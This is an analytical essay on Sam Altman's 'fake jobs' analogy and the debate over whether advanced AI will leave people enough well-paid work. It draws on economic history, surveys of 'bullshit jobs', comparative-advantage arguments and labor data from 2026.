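# Sam Altman's "Fake Jobs" Analogy and the Future of Work

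## What Altman said about fake jobs, and what it is meant to show

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2025 he published a short essay on his personal blog about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human thinking. Altman suggests in the essay that a farmer from a thousand years ago would call many of today's jobs fake, and he hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to people alive now.

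The comparison belongs to an old dispute about whether machines leave people without work. Many economists answer that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, because as people grow richer they want new things that somebody has to provide. They call the contrary assumption the lump-of-labor fallacy. Altman's farmer illustrates their answer but doesn't separate four questions that can have different answers: whether there will be new things to do, whether people rather than machines will do them, whether the work will pay enough to live on, and whether it will feel worthwhile. For example, a society could have endless things to do but use machines for all of them, or its people could be contentedly busy at work that earns them almost nothing.

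### The passage and the argument in it

Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that "the takeoff has started". He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, but concedes that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away". As consolation, he says the world will grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before, though he doesn't name any.

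Altman then says that, "if history is any guide", people "will figure out new things to do and new things to want", and he offers job change after the industrial revolution as a recent example. He adds that people might still have a role alongside more capable machines because humans are "hard-wired to care about other people" and, he thinks, do not care very much about machines.

Altman says a farmer from a thousand years ago would look at modern work and conclude that many of us "have fake jobs" and are "just playing games to entertain ourselves", since we already have "plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries". Altman hopes we would find the jobs of a thousand years from now "very fake" too, and he has "no doubt they will feel incredibly important and satisfying" to the people doing them.

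Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Someone in a poor farming society could not have seen the need for many modern jobs, and so would not have predicted them.
2. The jobs came into existence anyway, and they matter to the people who do them.
3. So when an observer cannot see why anyone would do some future job, that is weak evidence that nobody will.
4. People today stand to the far future roughly as the farmer stands to them. Their failure to imagine the jobs that come after AI is no evidence against those jobs.

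This removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't give a reason for optimism, because if people are bad at imagining future work, they would be just as bad at recognizing that there won't be any. Any positive support for Altman's view comes from the historical record and people's interest in one another, both discussed in the previous paragraph.

The first step also has a small gap, because the farmer in the essay fails to appreciate modern jobs, while the argument depends on his having failed to foresee them. Altman came close to drawing this distinction in October 2025, when Rowan Cheung interviewed him at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. As Landymore recounts in *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out, Maybe They Weren't Even...*, Cheung brought up a farmer of fifty years ago who would not have believed that the internet could create a billion jobs. Altman replied that the farmer would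 also look at what the two of them did all day and say "that's not real work". The two failures probably go together, since someone who sees no point in a job is unlikely to predict that anyone will pay for it, but only the failure of foresight bears on forecasts about AI.

Altman *hopes* that future jobs will look fake, which amounts to hoping for a world so rich that work can be that far removed from need. He does not doubt how the jobs will feel to the people doing them, which assumes that people will be doing them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, is to that assumption. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would do the new jobs too. The farmer passage does not mention pay. The closest Altman comes is a remark just before it that "we'll all get better stuff", which could be equally true of a population living on government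 transfers.

### Three meanings of "fake"

The word covers at least three different complaints about a job, and the analogy is only as good as the one it uses.

A job can be fake in the sense that nobody needs it to stay alive, which is the farmer's main standard. Altman told Cheung that someone who farms is "doing something people really need" and "keeping them alive". By that standard, a large part of any rich economy is fake. That needn't be an insult, because a country can employ large numbers of people in tourism or software only once very few have to grow food.

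A job can also be fake because it resembles a game or a luxury. Altman meant this when he told Cheung that the farmer would see modern workers as "playing a game to fill your time". This test overlaps with the survival test, but the two differ on some jobs. A tax inspector, for example, produces no food, but few people would mistake the job for play.

Mowshowitz doubts that either kind would baffle the farmer so much. He thinks the farmer would sort real jobs from fake ones much as a farmer does today, once somebody had explained the modern world to him and the shock had worn off. The farmer might judge many of the jobs unnecessary, the products of great luxury, but he already thought that about the people who served at his king's court. This seems right, and it weakens the first step of the argument, since the farmer already knew of luxury work. But he probably could not have guessed that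 millions of ordinary people would do the sort of work that a court once kept a few people for. The court example also raises a point that Altman leaves out, which is that courtiers had a living because a king had the wealth to keep them.

The third complaint is that a job is pointless, meaning nothing would be lost if everyone stopped doing it. Altman cannot mean this in the essay, given how important he expects future jobs to feel. But he did use "fake" this way in October 2025, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the messaging program Slack "does create a lot of fake work" in the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

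The anthropologist David Graeber wrote about pointless work in a 2013 essay on "bullshit jobs" and a 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*. He meant paid work so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence, but feels obliged to pretend otherwise. Graeber's definition relies on the worker's own judgment, whereas in Altman's story an outsider from a poorer age judges the work and the workers themselves are satisfied. A job can therefore seem fake to the farmer without meeting Graeber's definition. The reverse can also happen, as when a clerk on a modern farm fills in forms that no one reads, which is pointless work in the most necessary industry.

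If Graeber were right about how common such jobs are, much new work would not matter to the people who do it, which would undermine Altman's second step. Graeber relied on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. Academic studies with larger samples or different questions give lower figures. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Robert Dur and Max van Lent, 2019) used survey answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 8 percent considered their job socially useless, with another 17 percent unsure. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, 2021) used the European Working Conditions Survey, in which under 5 percent of workers in 2015 said that they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. That share had fallen over the previous decade, whereas Graeber's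 theory predicts a rise. *'Bullshit' After All?* (Simon Walo, 2023) found a share of 19 percent in American data, higher than in the other two studies, and the feeling was most common in some of the occupations Graeber had singled out, such as finance and sales.

Much of the spread in these figures probably comes from the wording. A person can feel useful to an employer without feeling that they contribute meaningfully "to the world". By any of these figures, most workers do not consider their own jobs pointless, so Altman's second step holds for the majority, though "incredibly important and satisfying" is a much stronger description than "not useless".

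### New things to do: from open question to firm belief

Altman made the historical argument long before he added the farmer to it. In 2014, he wrote in *Technology and wealth inequality* that the steam engine had put many manual workers out of their jobs, that factories then made the outlook seem worse, and that people found new kinds of work both times. But he was unsure whether this would happen again. He warned that if there turned out to be no new work "for billions of people", "we'll be faced with a new idle class". He also made an exception for the case that now matters most, writing, "If really great AI comes along, all bets are off". At the time, he took comfort in the fact that humans "still have the market cornered on new ideas".

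In a 2021 essay quoted in The Walrus, Altman wrote that people would still have jobs, though many of those jobs would not create much economic value as we now understand it. This is close to his fake-jobs idea, but it still raises the problem of how people would be paid.

By September 2024 Altman's doubt had gone. In *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), he wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if those things do not look like "real jobs" today. His example was a lamplighter rather than the farmer he used later. He wrote that many current jobs would have seemed "trifling wastes of time" to people a few hundred years ago, but that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. A critic at The Intrinsic Perspective took him to be calling the lamplighter's own job a waste of time, which is nearly the reverse of what he wrote. In February 2025, in *Three Observations*,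 he again predicted that people would find new things to do and "new ways to be useful to each other". That October he told Cowen that he put "almost no probability mass" on a world in which nobody has any meaning because AI does everything. He listed "new games to play" among the things people are great at finding, so he is evidently happy to accept the farmer's description.

His confidence rose as the AI he was forecasting grew stronger, which is the largest change in the series. He no longer makes the 2014 exemption for "really great AI", and he now applies the precedent of the industrial revolution to superintelligence as well. His earlier reason for comfort, people's monopoly on ideas, is also gone by his own account. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expected systems that "can figure out novel insights" in 2026, and in December 2026 he said that even the current models can plainly make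 new discoveries. He now relies on people's interest in other people instead. He does not explain in any of these texts why he dropped the exemption.

The December remark comes from a podcast by the investment firm a16z, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 transcribed in *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026). In the transcript, one of Altman's hosts says that history is no longer a reliable guide. Some coverage attributes this claim to Altman, which would badly undercut the farmer passage. Altman himself recommended reading about the Renaissance, because he expects the coming change to feel more like that than like the industrial revolution, when mindless factory shifts made people's days feel less human. He also admitted, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, that "it's hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly.

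### Pay, pace and hours

Altman has sounded worried about pay for years. In his 2021 essay he predicted that employers would eventually pay almost nothing for many sorts of work. In *Three Observations* he thought the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". At a BlackRock summit in March 2026, he said that this balance changes if it is hard in many current jobs "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He added that he did not think anyone knew what to do about it.

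Altman's preferred remedy has changed. In 2014 he worked through the cost of paying every American adult a basic income of, say, $15,000 a year. By April 2026, according to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, he believed in the idea less than he once had, because a fixed payment would not meet the real need. In the December podcast he talked about prices instead, saying that AI is "massively deflationary", so GDP might fall while the quality of life rises a lot. But cheap goods help a person with no income much less than someone with some, and Altman had predicted in *Three Observations* that land and luxury goods could become far more expensive. Chris McKay made a related complaint in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, that the lamplighter was surrounded by unimaginable prosperity in his own day too but had no access to it.

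Altman has changed his mind about how quickly AI will eliminate jobs. In May 2026 he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports his explanation, which starts with his own messages. He had let an AI answer them under the label "this is Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because "we really do care about people". One executive's experience with his own messages is weak evidence for a forecast about employment. He did not rule out that the losses might still come. In October 2026 he told Stanford business students that AI will entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect, as Fore (2026) reports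 in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*. The two statements are compatible if enough new work appears.

Altman also no longer suggests that AI will bring more leisure. In February 2025 he could imagine a world in which people "have much more time to enjoy with our families". In July 2026, on a podcast criticised in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...* (Tangermann, 2026), he said that mass technology had never delivered the four-hour work week and that he did not expect AI to. He predicted that people will be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be" and will complain, but that "secretly we're going to be happy".

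In *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks how much of this is salesmanship. He notes that American opinion has turned sharply against AI, and that OpenAI gains from looking friendlier to workers than its rival Anthropic, whose chief executive warns loudly of job losses. But Smith calls Altman's shift "more evolution than revolution", and the dates support him on the central claim, which Altman was making without reservation by September 2024. There is more reason to suspect salesmanship in the May 2026 reassurance, which Altman gave without citing any jobs figures while OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing.

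## The case from history: work is not a fixed amount

The argument behind Altman's farmer analogy is about two centuries old, and many economists with no commercial interest in it have made it. When a machine makes something cheaper, buyers have money left over. They spend it on other things, because people's wants have no known limit, and somebody has to provide those things. The machine therefore moves work from one trade to another without reducing the total.

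### Where the freed workers go

Imagine a country of 100 workers, where 40 farm and 60 make everything else. Each earns one coin a week, and competition keeps the price of every product down to the wages of the people who made it. The country therefore spends 40 coins a week on food and 60 on other things. Then a better plough doubles what a farmer can grow. The price of food halves, and people eat a tenth more. Growing that much would have taken 44 farmers with the old plough, but it takes 22 with the new one, so the other 18 lose their jobs.

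The food bill has meanwhile fallen from 40 coins to 22. That leaves 78 coins for other things instead of 60, and the extra 18 are exactly enough to employ the 18 former farmers as carpenters, teachers or musicians. People now eat slightly better and have 30 percent more of everything else.

The sums work out only once the 18 are back at work, since until then they have no wages to spend. A country can get stuck before that point, with too little spending to create the new jobs, and governments and central banks try to prevent this by supporting spending. The kind of new jobs also depends on who gets the savings. If landowners held food prices high and kept the difference, the new jobs would be in providing what landowners wanted to buy.

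The example also assumes that people will do the new work, which is easy to overlook because a plough could not do it. If a machine could also build furniture and teach music for much less than a coin a week, households would still want more furniture and lessons, but they would buy them from the machine's owner. The 18 coins would not reach the former farmers.

### The fallacy and the people accused of it

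The name of the lump-of-labor fallacy goes back to an 1891 article by David Schloss on why working men disliked piece-work (pay by the item rather than by the hour). Schloss blamed a belief that "there is a certain fixed amount of work to be done", which led each man to work slowly and leave some for the others. He said explicitly that this had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he favored an eight-hour day himself. Walker traces what happened to the phrase afterwards in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*.

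Later economists nevertheless used the phrase to argue against shorter hours. Generations of students learned it from two introductory textbooks, Raymond Bye's from the 1920s and then Paul Samuelson's. Walker complains that neither author gave evidence that anyone held the belief. He also found three economics dictionaries that agree on what the fallacy is but each give a different reason why it is wrong. Campaigners for shorter hours have disowned the belief for more than a century, and they have had better arguments. The economist Sydney Chapman, for example, argued in 1909 that rested workers produce more per hour, which can lower costs and so increase sales and hiring.

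Walker's complaint doesn't change the economics of the farm example, because the amount of work isn't fixed. But it is a good reason to check what pessimists about AI assume before accusing them of the fallacy. As the economist Daniel Susskind has pointed out, someone who thinks AI will also do the additional work isn't assuming that the amount of work is fixed.

The fallacy charge also leaves out how long new jobs take to appear. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory" (the "lump of labor")* (2017) reprints a 1917 passage in which the labor economist Robert Hoxie granted that the economists were right about society as a whole in the long run, but wrote that for the workers "there is no society as a whole". A weaver of fifty gains little from jobs that will open in another town when he is seventy, so he can oppose the loom without misunderstanding economics.

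### Ricardo's doubt and Keynes's forecast

David Ricardo was less sure than later economists that workers displaced by machines would find other work. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he took back his earlier opinion. He had believed that if machines quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, the stocking trade would discharge some workers, but the capital that had employed them would employ them on something else. He still agreed with Adam Smith that the appetite for food is limited "by the narrow capacity of the human stomach", while the desire for comforts and ornaments has no certain limit. But he no longer thought this was enough to protect workers.

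He reasoned from an arithmetical example in which a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In a normal year his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessaries, which replaces the wages and gives him £2,000 profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine worth £7,500, while the rest produce £7,500 worth of necessaries. After he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 is left for the next year's wages. He has lost nothing, because his capital still adds up to £20,000 and the machine will keep his profit at £2,000, but he can now pay for less than half as much labor.

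Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". The size of the effect in his example depends on employers paying wages out of a stock set aside the year before, an idea economists later dropped. He also expected new savings to restore the demand for labor eventually, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad. But it is still possible, as he argued, for owners to do as well as ever from a machine while the demand for labor falls.

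Ricardo also considered a farmer who replaces fifty men with horses. He thought the men could still find work in manufacturing or as servants if the farm's output grew enough to pay for them. He relied on the same premise as the farm example, and stated it elsewhere in the chapter: "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes called it "technological unemployment" when people find ways of saving labor faster than they find new uses for it. Skidelsky (2012) notes in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes distinguished this from the unemployment that slumps cause. Keynes considered it a passing phase and expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher within a century. People would then have so little work left that they might share it out in three-hour shifts or a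 fifteen-hour week.

Incomes rose about as much as Keynes predicted, but the fifteen-hour week never came. Americans worked nearly 49 hours a week on average in 1929, and a full-time job still takes about 40. People apparently preferred to take most of the gain as more goods and services, which is good evidence that they still wanted more at the incomes they reached.

Keynes had allowed for something like this. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which people feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbors. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. If they account for much of the growth in demand, there will always be new work, but it may not leave people more satisfied overall, because one household can move up the ranking only if another moves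 down.

### What happened when the farm jobs went

About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 percent do now. Almost all the farm jobs disappeared, but the country did not end up with mass unemployment. Economists use the term "structural change" for this movement of spending and employment between sectors as an economy grows richer, typically from farms to factories to services.

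It could have happened for either of two reasons. One is income elasticity, which is how strongly spending on a good rises with income. The elasticity of food is low, so a family whose income doubles is more likely to buy a better kitchen or a holiday than twice as much bread. The other is price. Productivity grew faster in farming than in, say, hairdressing, so food became cheaper relative to haircuts and took up less of the family budget. In *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (2021), Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated the two effects together, using household data from the United States and India and postwar national figures for 39 countries, and attributed over 75 percent of structural change to income effects.

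This is encouraging for Altman's side because it suggests that growth shifts spending toward new sectors. The economist Alex Imas builds on this to argue that richer people will spend more on services from other people. But an income elasticity describes what people buy, and it would be the same if machines supplied all of it.

The most direct evidence on new work comes from *New Frontiers* (David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, 2024), which estimates that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. The paper dates each title by comparing successive editions of an index of job titles that the US Census Bureau maintains to classify what people write on their forms. Some of the new jobs, such as wind turbine technician, needed a new technology, but others, such as sommelier, mainly needed richer customers.

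The 60 percent is an estimate, because the census does not count how many people hold each title. A new title can also describe a narrower version of an old job. The index lists only jobs that people hold, so it would not include a new task that machines did from the start. Autor and his co-authors show that there was plenty of new work for people, but not what share of all new work people got.

Their results on pay are less encouraging. Until 1980 most new work appeared in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, but since then it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. They also found that automation has reduced the demand for labor more strongly in the past four decades than before, while the effect of technologies that help workers has not grown to match.

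### The argument in 2026

David George, a partner at the investment firm a16z, makes the current version of the case in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). He calls fear of mass unemployment the lump-of-labor fallacy "with updated branding". Besides the farm story, he cites the spreadsheet, after which the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. His most detailed example is travel agencies. They employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their workers' average weekly earnings have risen from 87 percent of the overall average to 99 percent.

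George says that the displaced agents found work elsewhere, but he infers this from the employment rate of the whole population, which is about the same as in 2000 after adjusting for age. That rate can hold steady even if some agents retire early or take worse jobs. Agents' earnings may also have risen partly because the agencies cut their lowest-paid staff first. George also slightly overstates the research on new work. He says that most of the jobs created since 1940 did not exist then, but the finding is about the share of all workers in 2018 whose jobs did not exist in 1940.

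A larger weakness is how he describes his opponents. He admits in a footnote that demand for some things has a limit, since a household with two cars rarely wants a third, but says demand for thinking is nowhere near its limit. He writes that the fear of an AI job apocalypse "only works if you assume human wants and ideas suddenly freeze". But it works equally well if wants keep growing and machines satisfy them, and his only answer to that version is the precedents.

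Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, points out that a16z has billions invested in AI and would suffer if the public came to see AI as a job-killer. He adds that the studies George cites are real. For instance, in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, more than 90 percent of firms said that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The main exception is a Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers since late 2022.

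### The record under AI so far

American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and 178,000 people left the workforce. Hourly wages rose 3 percent in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years. With immigration down and the baby boomers retiring, some economists think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence of healthy demand for workers than it would have been a few years ago.

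White-collar employment looks worse than total employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study employment. The report's researchers extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than that trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, which would explain why the change barely shows in unemployment figures. They also caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may account for part of the gap.

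Companies blame few layoffs on AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.6 million layoffs a month nationwide for all reasons. The count omits hiring freezes and jobs that employers leave unfilled, and it depends on what companies choose to say. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, and it is hard to believe that AI's real effect shrank that much in five months.

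Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists forecast one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displaces workers on a larger scale. One of them, Joseph Briggs, notes that routine jobs have historically disappeared in recessions, so a period of growth may hide how many are vulnerable. Altman admitted in May 2026 that he had expected more entry-level losses by then. His admission is consistent with these figures, but the losses may also only be delayed.

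The farm story and the 2026 figures can't settle what would happen under general automation, when machines can do every economically useful task, including newly invented ones, at least as well as people. So far, displaced workers could find other work because machines were still bad at something. Farmers' children took office jobs because tractors couldn't keep accounts, and data centers now employ builders because AI cannot yet put up the buildings itself. An optimist and a pessimist about general automation would both expect low unemployment while such gaps remain, so low unemployment now doesn't support one view over the other. The white-collar shortfall doesn't support the pessimist either, since jobs also disappeared from one sector while others grew after the tractor arrived.

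## The case against: machines that could do the new jobs too

Most serious critics of Altman's analogy accept that there will always be more work to do, but doubt that people will do it. Mowshowitz argues that people used to build tools that made them more capable, which gave them more to do. He thinks the AI in Altman's essay is more than a tool, because people would no longer be the smartest minds or the most capable agents. He writes that unless a task only counts when a human does it, "an AI does the new job too".

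Mowshowitz also sees a tension in the essay. Altman imagines manufacturers building the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, after which those robots dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots. Yet he treats job change after the industrial revolution as a guide to what comes next. Mowshowitz cannot see how anyone could expect robots by 2028 and superintelligence by 2035 and still think people will mostly carry on as usual with better equipment.

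The robots do weaken the precedent, because every earlier machine created some work for people in making and maintaining it. Tractors, for example, couldn't build or repair tractors. Altman could reply that people will do the jobs in which customers want a human being. But the industrial revolution would then be little evidence for his view, since mill owners didn't hire workers to provide human contact.

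### Two forces

Susskind (2026) develops the objection in more detail in *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. He begins with two effects of new machines. They substitute for workers at some tasks, which lowers demand for human work, and they complement workers by raising demand for human work at tasks machines cannot yet do. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery, saw the first effect but underrated the second, as did most people who later warned that machines would take jobs. So far the second effect has been stronger.

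Susskind divides the second effect into three parts:

- Machines make workers better at their remaining tasks, as satellite navigation does for a taxi driver in an unfamiliar town.
- They make the economy bigger, so people buy more.
- They change what people buy. Nobody in the Britain of the 1780s could have predicted that a national health service would one day employ more people than the number of men then working on all the country's farms.

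Altman's farmer passage relies mainly on changes in what people buy. But all three help workers only while people can do the relevant tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Satellite navigation, for example, stops helping taxi drivers once cars drive themselves. As machines improve, they displace people from more tasks and leave fewer tasks for them to move into.

Susskind's best illustration is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov came to believe that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone. Such teams dominated an online tournament in 2005. But in 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and played a hundred games against the best existing program, winning the match without losing a game. A human partner now adds nothing to the best programs. Mowshowitz uses the same history against Altman's idea that some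 people will "plug in" to machines to keep up. It shows that a fruitful partnership between people and machines can end, though many jobs lack the fixed rules and clear winner of chess.

Susskind's employment figures are less convincing. British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, which shows that growing output need not create jobs in the same industry, but the optimists never said it would. He also compares AT&T, which had 758,611 employees in 1964 when it was America's most valuable company, with Apple, which had 132,000 in 2018. But Apple pays other firms to make its phones, so most of the people who work on them aren't Apple employees. He cites a more relevant finding that industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a percent of American employment. Even so, a large share of workers can have job titles that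 are new since 1940, because new kinds of job also appear in old industries.

Susskind's *Technological Unemployment* (2021) cites better evidence from a study of American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The substituting effect was the stronger one across the whole economy, at least in those years.

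In his 2020 book, which has the same title as the lecture, Susskind argues that people who accuse pessimists of the lump-of-labor fallacy often commit a fallacy of their own. He says they assume that any additional work must involve tasks that humans "are best placed to perform" (quoted in Willmore, 2020, *Daniel Susskind A World Without Work*). His argument doesn't require machines that can do everything, and he expects people to keep some tasks because of law, cost, custom or customers' preferences. But nothing in economics guarantees that those tasks would provide enough decently paid work for everyone.

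He offers this as a scenario, not a forecast. In the short and medium run he expects there to be enough work, though people may lack the skills for it, live in the wrong place or feel that it isn't for people like them. After that he thinks the demand for human work could decline gradually, "not with a bang, but a withering". The decline might lower pay before it reduces the number of jobs.

A critical review of Susskind's book in UnHerd, a British online magazine, argues that tools have always turned skilled tasks into routine ones. A plastic ruler lets anyone draw the straight lines that once took a gifted draughtsman, but the draughtsman's mind can also design a cathedral. The reviewer considers AI another mindless tool, suited to games and pattern recognition, and asks why employment and productivity figures show no revolution. The claim about AI's limits was easier to defend in 2020,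 before AI systems could do such a wide range of work. A client also has little reason to care whether a conscious mind designed the cathedral, as long as it stands. The point about evidence is easier to defend today, since the employment figures of 2026 are still ambiguous, but Susskind was describing a danger for later in the century.

### The comparison with horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming before tractors replaced them altogether. The history of horses shows that a long record of success can end. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million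 were left, although demand for transport had kept growing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that someone in the early 1900s could have cited the animals' resilience to dismiss fears about engines as a "lump of equine labor fallacy".

The comparison assumes that people, like horses, will run out of things they do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in 2018 that it fails because a displaced person can learn a new and more complex task, while a horse can only pull. In their model, displaced workers also become cheaper, which gives firms a reason to invent tasks for them. Susskind asks why nobody invented new tasks for horses when they became cheap, and answers that horses had no useful abilities left that machines could not match. People still have many such abilities, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply works for now, but it would not work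 under general automation.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also mention that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. But these powers would protect people's incomes rather than their jobs, and ownership is very unequal. They quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth. Someone with no capital and no saleable skills would have to rely on politics.

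### Comparative advantage and its limit

Noah Smith (2024) gives the best economic reply to the critics in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

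Smith applies this to a doctor. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. Using the computing power for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient. If AI makes society very rich, patients might pay the doctor far more than $200.

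The argument works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Smith thinks compute does this, because chips are very hard to make and human brains don't use them. But both people and machines need energy. If AI's owners could turn energy directly into more AI, they might outbid everyone else for fuel and even food. He thinks horses lost out in roughly this way, because city land and the human effort of caring for them became more valuable in other uses. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that good jobs were possible, and he suggested laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy.

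Comparative advantage ensures that there is always something a person could usefully do, but it doesn't ensure that the work pays enough to live on. Suppose a firm doesn't care whether a person or a machine checks its accounts. If the machine time that replaces an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $40, she can charge up to $40, or $80,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If the machine time falls to $5, she can earn at most $10,000 a year, and at 50 cents, $1,000. Cheaper goods would make up for part of the loss, but her rent might not fall. The two lower wages are below the legal minimum in most rich countries, so employers there couldn't legally hire her at those rates.

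Smith answers the objection that compute will become very cheap by arguing that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the cost of diverting it to lesser tasks keeps rising "without limit". He is right that the cost can't reach zero while AI has other valuable uses. But the price of compute depends on the least valuable use buyers still pay for, and as supply grows, they can afford less valuable uses. In his example, once there is enough compute for all the $2,000 engineering work, any extra goes to the patients, and the human doctor loses the appointment. Whether machine time costs $40 or 50 cents therefore depends on how fast supply grows compared with demand, which can't be worked out from comparative advantage.

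### Restrepo's model

Restrepo, one of the two economists behind the robot study, has since modeled this situation. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the model as a formal version of the kind of argument Smith makes, though its results are less optimistic.

Restrepo (2025) makes two main assumptions in *We Won't be Missed*. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that computers can do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do through machines, and even therapy, because he thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. The second is that total compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and the owners of compute earn what they add to output.

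Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests the arts and hospitality as examples. In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. No bottleneck work stays exclusive to people through comparative advantage, because a fixed number of workers would then hold back the whole economy, and at some point it becomes worthwhile to use machines for that work too.

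When machines do a worker's most compute-intensive task, the worker's wage is

*W* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is the compute needed to reproduce the person's work, and *A* is what one unit of compute adds to output. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than this amount, because at a higher wage it would be profitable to automate their work. The same rule sets the bookkeeper's $40 ceiling.

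Now suppose that all work is a bottleneck and that replacing every worker would take 100 units of compute. When the economy has 100 units, output is worth 200 units and wages make up half of it. When it has 9,900 units, output is 50 times as large, but total wages are the same. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages, has fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero as compute grows.

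In this model the value of compute settles at a constant level above zero, whereas Smith expects it to rise without limit. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Better technology then makes both people and compute more productive, and his equations imply that wages keep growing. For example, if compute grows by 10 percent a year and technology improves by 5 percent, wages grow by about 5 percent and output by about 15. Because wages grow more slowly than output, workers' share of income still shrinks toward zero.

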